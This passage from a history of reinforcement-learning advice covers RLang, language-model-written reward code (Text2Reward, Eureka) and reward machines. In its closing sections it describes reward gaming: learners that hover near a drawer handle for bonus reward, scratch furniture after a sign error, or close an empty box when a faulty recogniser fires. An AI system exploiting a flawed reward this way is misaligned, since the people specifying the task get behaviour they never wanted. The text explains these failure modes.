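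A learned interpreter's errors are also harder to see. A coach who knew CLang could read a wrong rule and fix it. To find the fault with "jump", Goyal and colleagues had to calculate how each action correlated with the extra reward over all of training.

Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023) extended LEARN in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and tested the new version on 15 tasks from the same game. They report that learners using it completed the tasks more often on average than learners using the original.

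### Describing the world instead of the action

RLang, a formal language whose main version dates from 2023, brought back the hand-designed advice language. Its designers noted that earlier languages each covered one part of the problem, such as the reward or the policy. RLang covers all of them, including the effects of actions. For example, an adviser can state that stepping into lava ends the game without recommending an action or setting a reward. A compiler turns such statements into a partial model of the world and a partial policy, which different learning algorithms can use.

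This adds a fifth place for advice to the four described at the start of this history. A learner with a model of the world can try a step in the model first, so it can give the step into lava a low value without taking it. This approach is also close to what McCarthy wanted, since he preferred statements of fact to commands.

In 2024 Benjamin Spiegel and colleagues added the step RLang had lacked, using a language model to translate English advice into RLang. Their learner combines the translated knowledge with its own practice. This is almost the same as the soccer design of 2004, which also translated English into a formal language for a learner, but the translator is better. The CLang parsers had to get most of their information about coaching from 300 sentence pairs, whereas a language model has already learned from enormous amounts of English and program code.

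The terms of the formal language still have to be connected to the game. If a player's advice mentions lava, some program has to detect lava in the state, and a language model cannot supply a measurement that the learner doesn't receive. In soccer, the advice "spread out" is easier to formalize than it was, because a model can propose a formula based on the distances between teammates. But advice that the players should look less tired is as hard to use as it was in 2004, because the learner receives no measurement of how tired they look.

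Another recent approach treats advice as evidence about the rules of a game. The learner considers many possible sets of rules, and a language model estimates how likely another player would be to give the advice under each set. Suppose the learner initially thinks water is equally likely to be deadly or harmless. If a player would say "keep out of the water" with probability 0.8 if water is deadly and 0.1 if it is harmless, then hearing this advice raises the probability that water is deadly from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89.

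One safe swim would then refute the advice completely, whereas RATLE would have needed a series of small corrections. But a cautious learner might never swim, so it would keep treating the advice as true.

### Reward functions written as code

In 2023 two systems, Text2Reward and Eureka, used a language model to write rewards, mostly for simulated robots. The model receives a task in English and code describing the simulator, including the names of the available measurements. It writes a short program that calculates a reward at every step. An ordinary reinforcement learner then trains on that reward.

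With Text2Reward, a person can watch the trained robot and ask in English for changes, and a language model rewrites the reward code. Eureka automates the revision. Its language model writes several reward programs, a learner trains with each, and the model receives a report on the results before it writes the next set. The Eureka paper reports that these rewards outperformed those written by human experts on most of the 29 test tasks.

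The model writes Python, so no one has to design a special language for this. Conflicting advice should also be easier to handle. A model given both "hold the ball when no opponent is near" and "pass to an open teammate" can write one program that holds the ball until an opponent approaches, though it may not always choose the combination the person meant. In 2004, the adviser had to work out such a combination alone.

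Neither system restricts the model to potentials, so bonuses can still change which policy is best, as they did with the circling bicycle. Suppose the task is to open a drawer, and the model writes code that gives a reward of up to 0.5 per step for keeping the robot's gripper near the handle and 10 for opening the drawer, which ends the episode. With γ at 0.99, staying beside the handle forever has a discounted return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, so the best policy leaves the drawer shut. If the code used the 0.5 as a potential, each step spent at the handle would give a reward of −0.005, and opening the drawer would remain the best policy.

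A request not to scratch the furniture, however, needs a plain penalty, as "don't foul anyone" did. The model therefore has to classify each phrase as a hint or a wish, although English rarely marks the difference.

A mistranslation also does more lasting harm in a reward than in a Q-value. The keepaway learner could discover that holding the ball near an opponent was a mistake, because its reward, the length of the game, didn't depend on the advice. If a generated program gets the sign wrong and rewards the robot for scratching the furniture, the robot will learn to scratch it, because it has no other standard by which to reject the advice.

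Eureka uses a separate measure of success, which somebody supplies for each task, to compare the reward programs the model writes and discard the bad ones. Refinement has in effect moved from the learner's weights to the text of the program. Each correction now requires a whole training run, and refinement catches only the errors that affect the measure of success. If that measure covers whether a drawer is open but not damage to the furniture, scratches go unnoticed. With Text2Reward, the person watching has to catch them.

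### A formal language again, in 2025

Code can also be wrong because the program has no reliable measurement to use, as is normal when a robot sees the world through a camera. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) object that earlier systems connected language to such images either by hand or with massive datasets. Their system starts from a formal statement of the task and learns the connection from limited data.

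The statement takes the form of a reward machine, a small diagram of stages joined by events, with rewards attached to the moves between stages. For "put the ball in the box, then close the lid", the machine stays in its first stage until the ball is in the box, then moves to the second, and gives the reward when the lid closes. RATLE's memory units kept track of a two-step plan in much the same way. A reward machine also records the order of events, which LEARN's fractions do not.

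The system learns to recognise the events from recordings of behaviour labelled with the facts that hold at each moment. Li and colleagues used 350 labelled recordings. Because the system learns each event separately, a user can combine events into new tasks without collecting recordings of each combination. In simple cases, a language model could write the machine from an English sentence, but the trained learner takes its task in the formal language.

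The vocabulary is therefore limited to facts that somebody chose to label, and the recognisers for those facts can be wrong. If the recogniser for "the ball is in the box" also responds when the ball is just in front of the box, the machine moves on too early, and the learner can collect its reward by leaving the ball there and closing an empty box. CLang's rules about the ball's position did not need a recogniser, because the soccer simulator supplied the coordinates.
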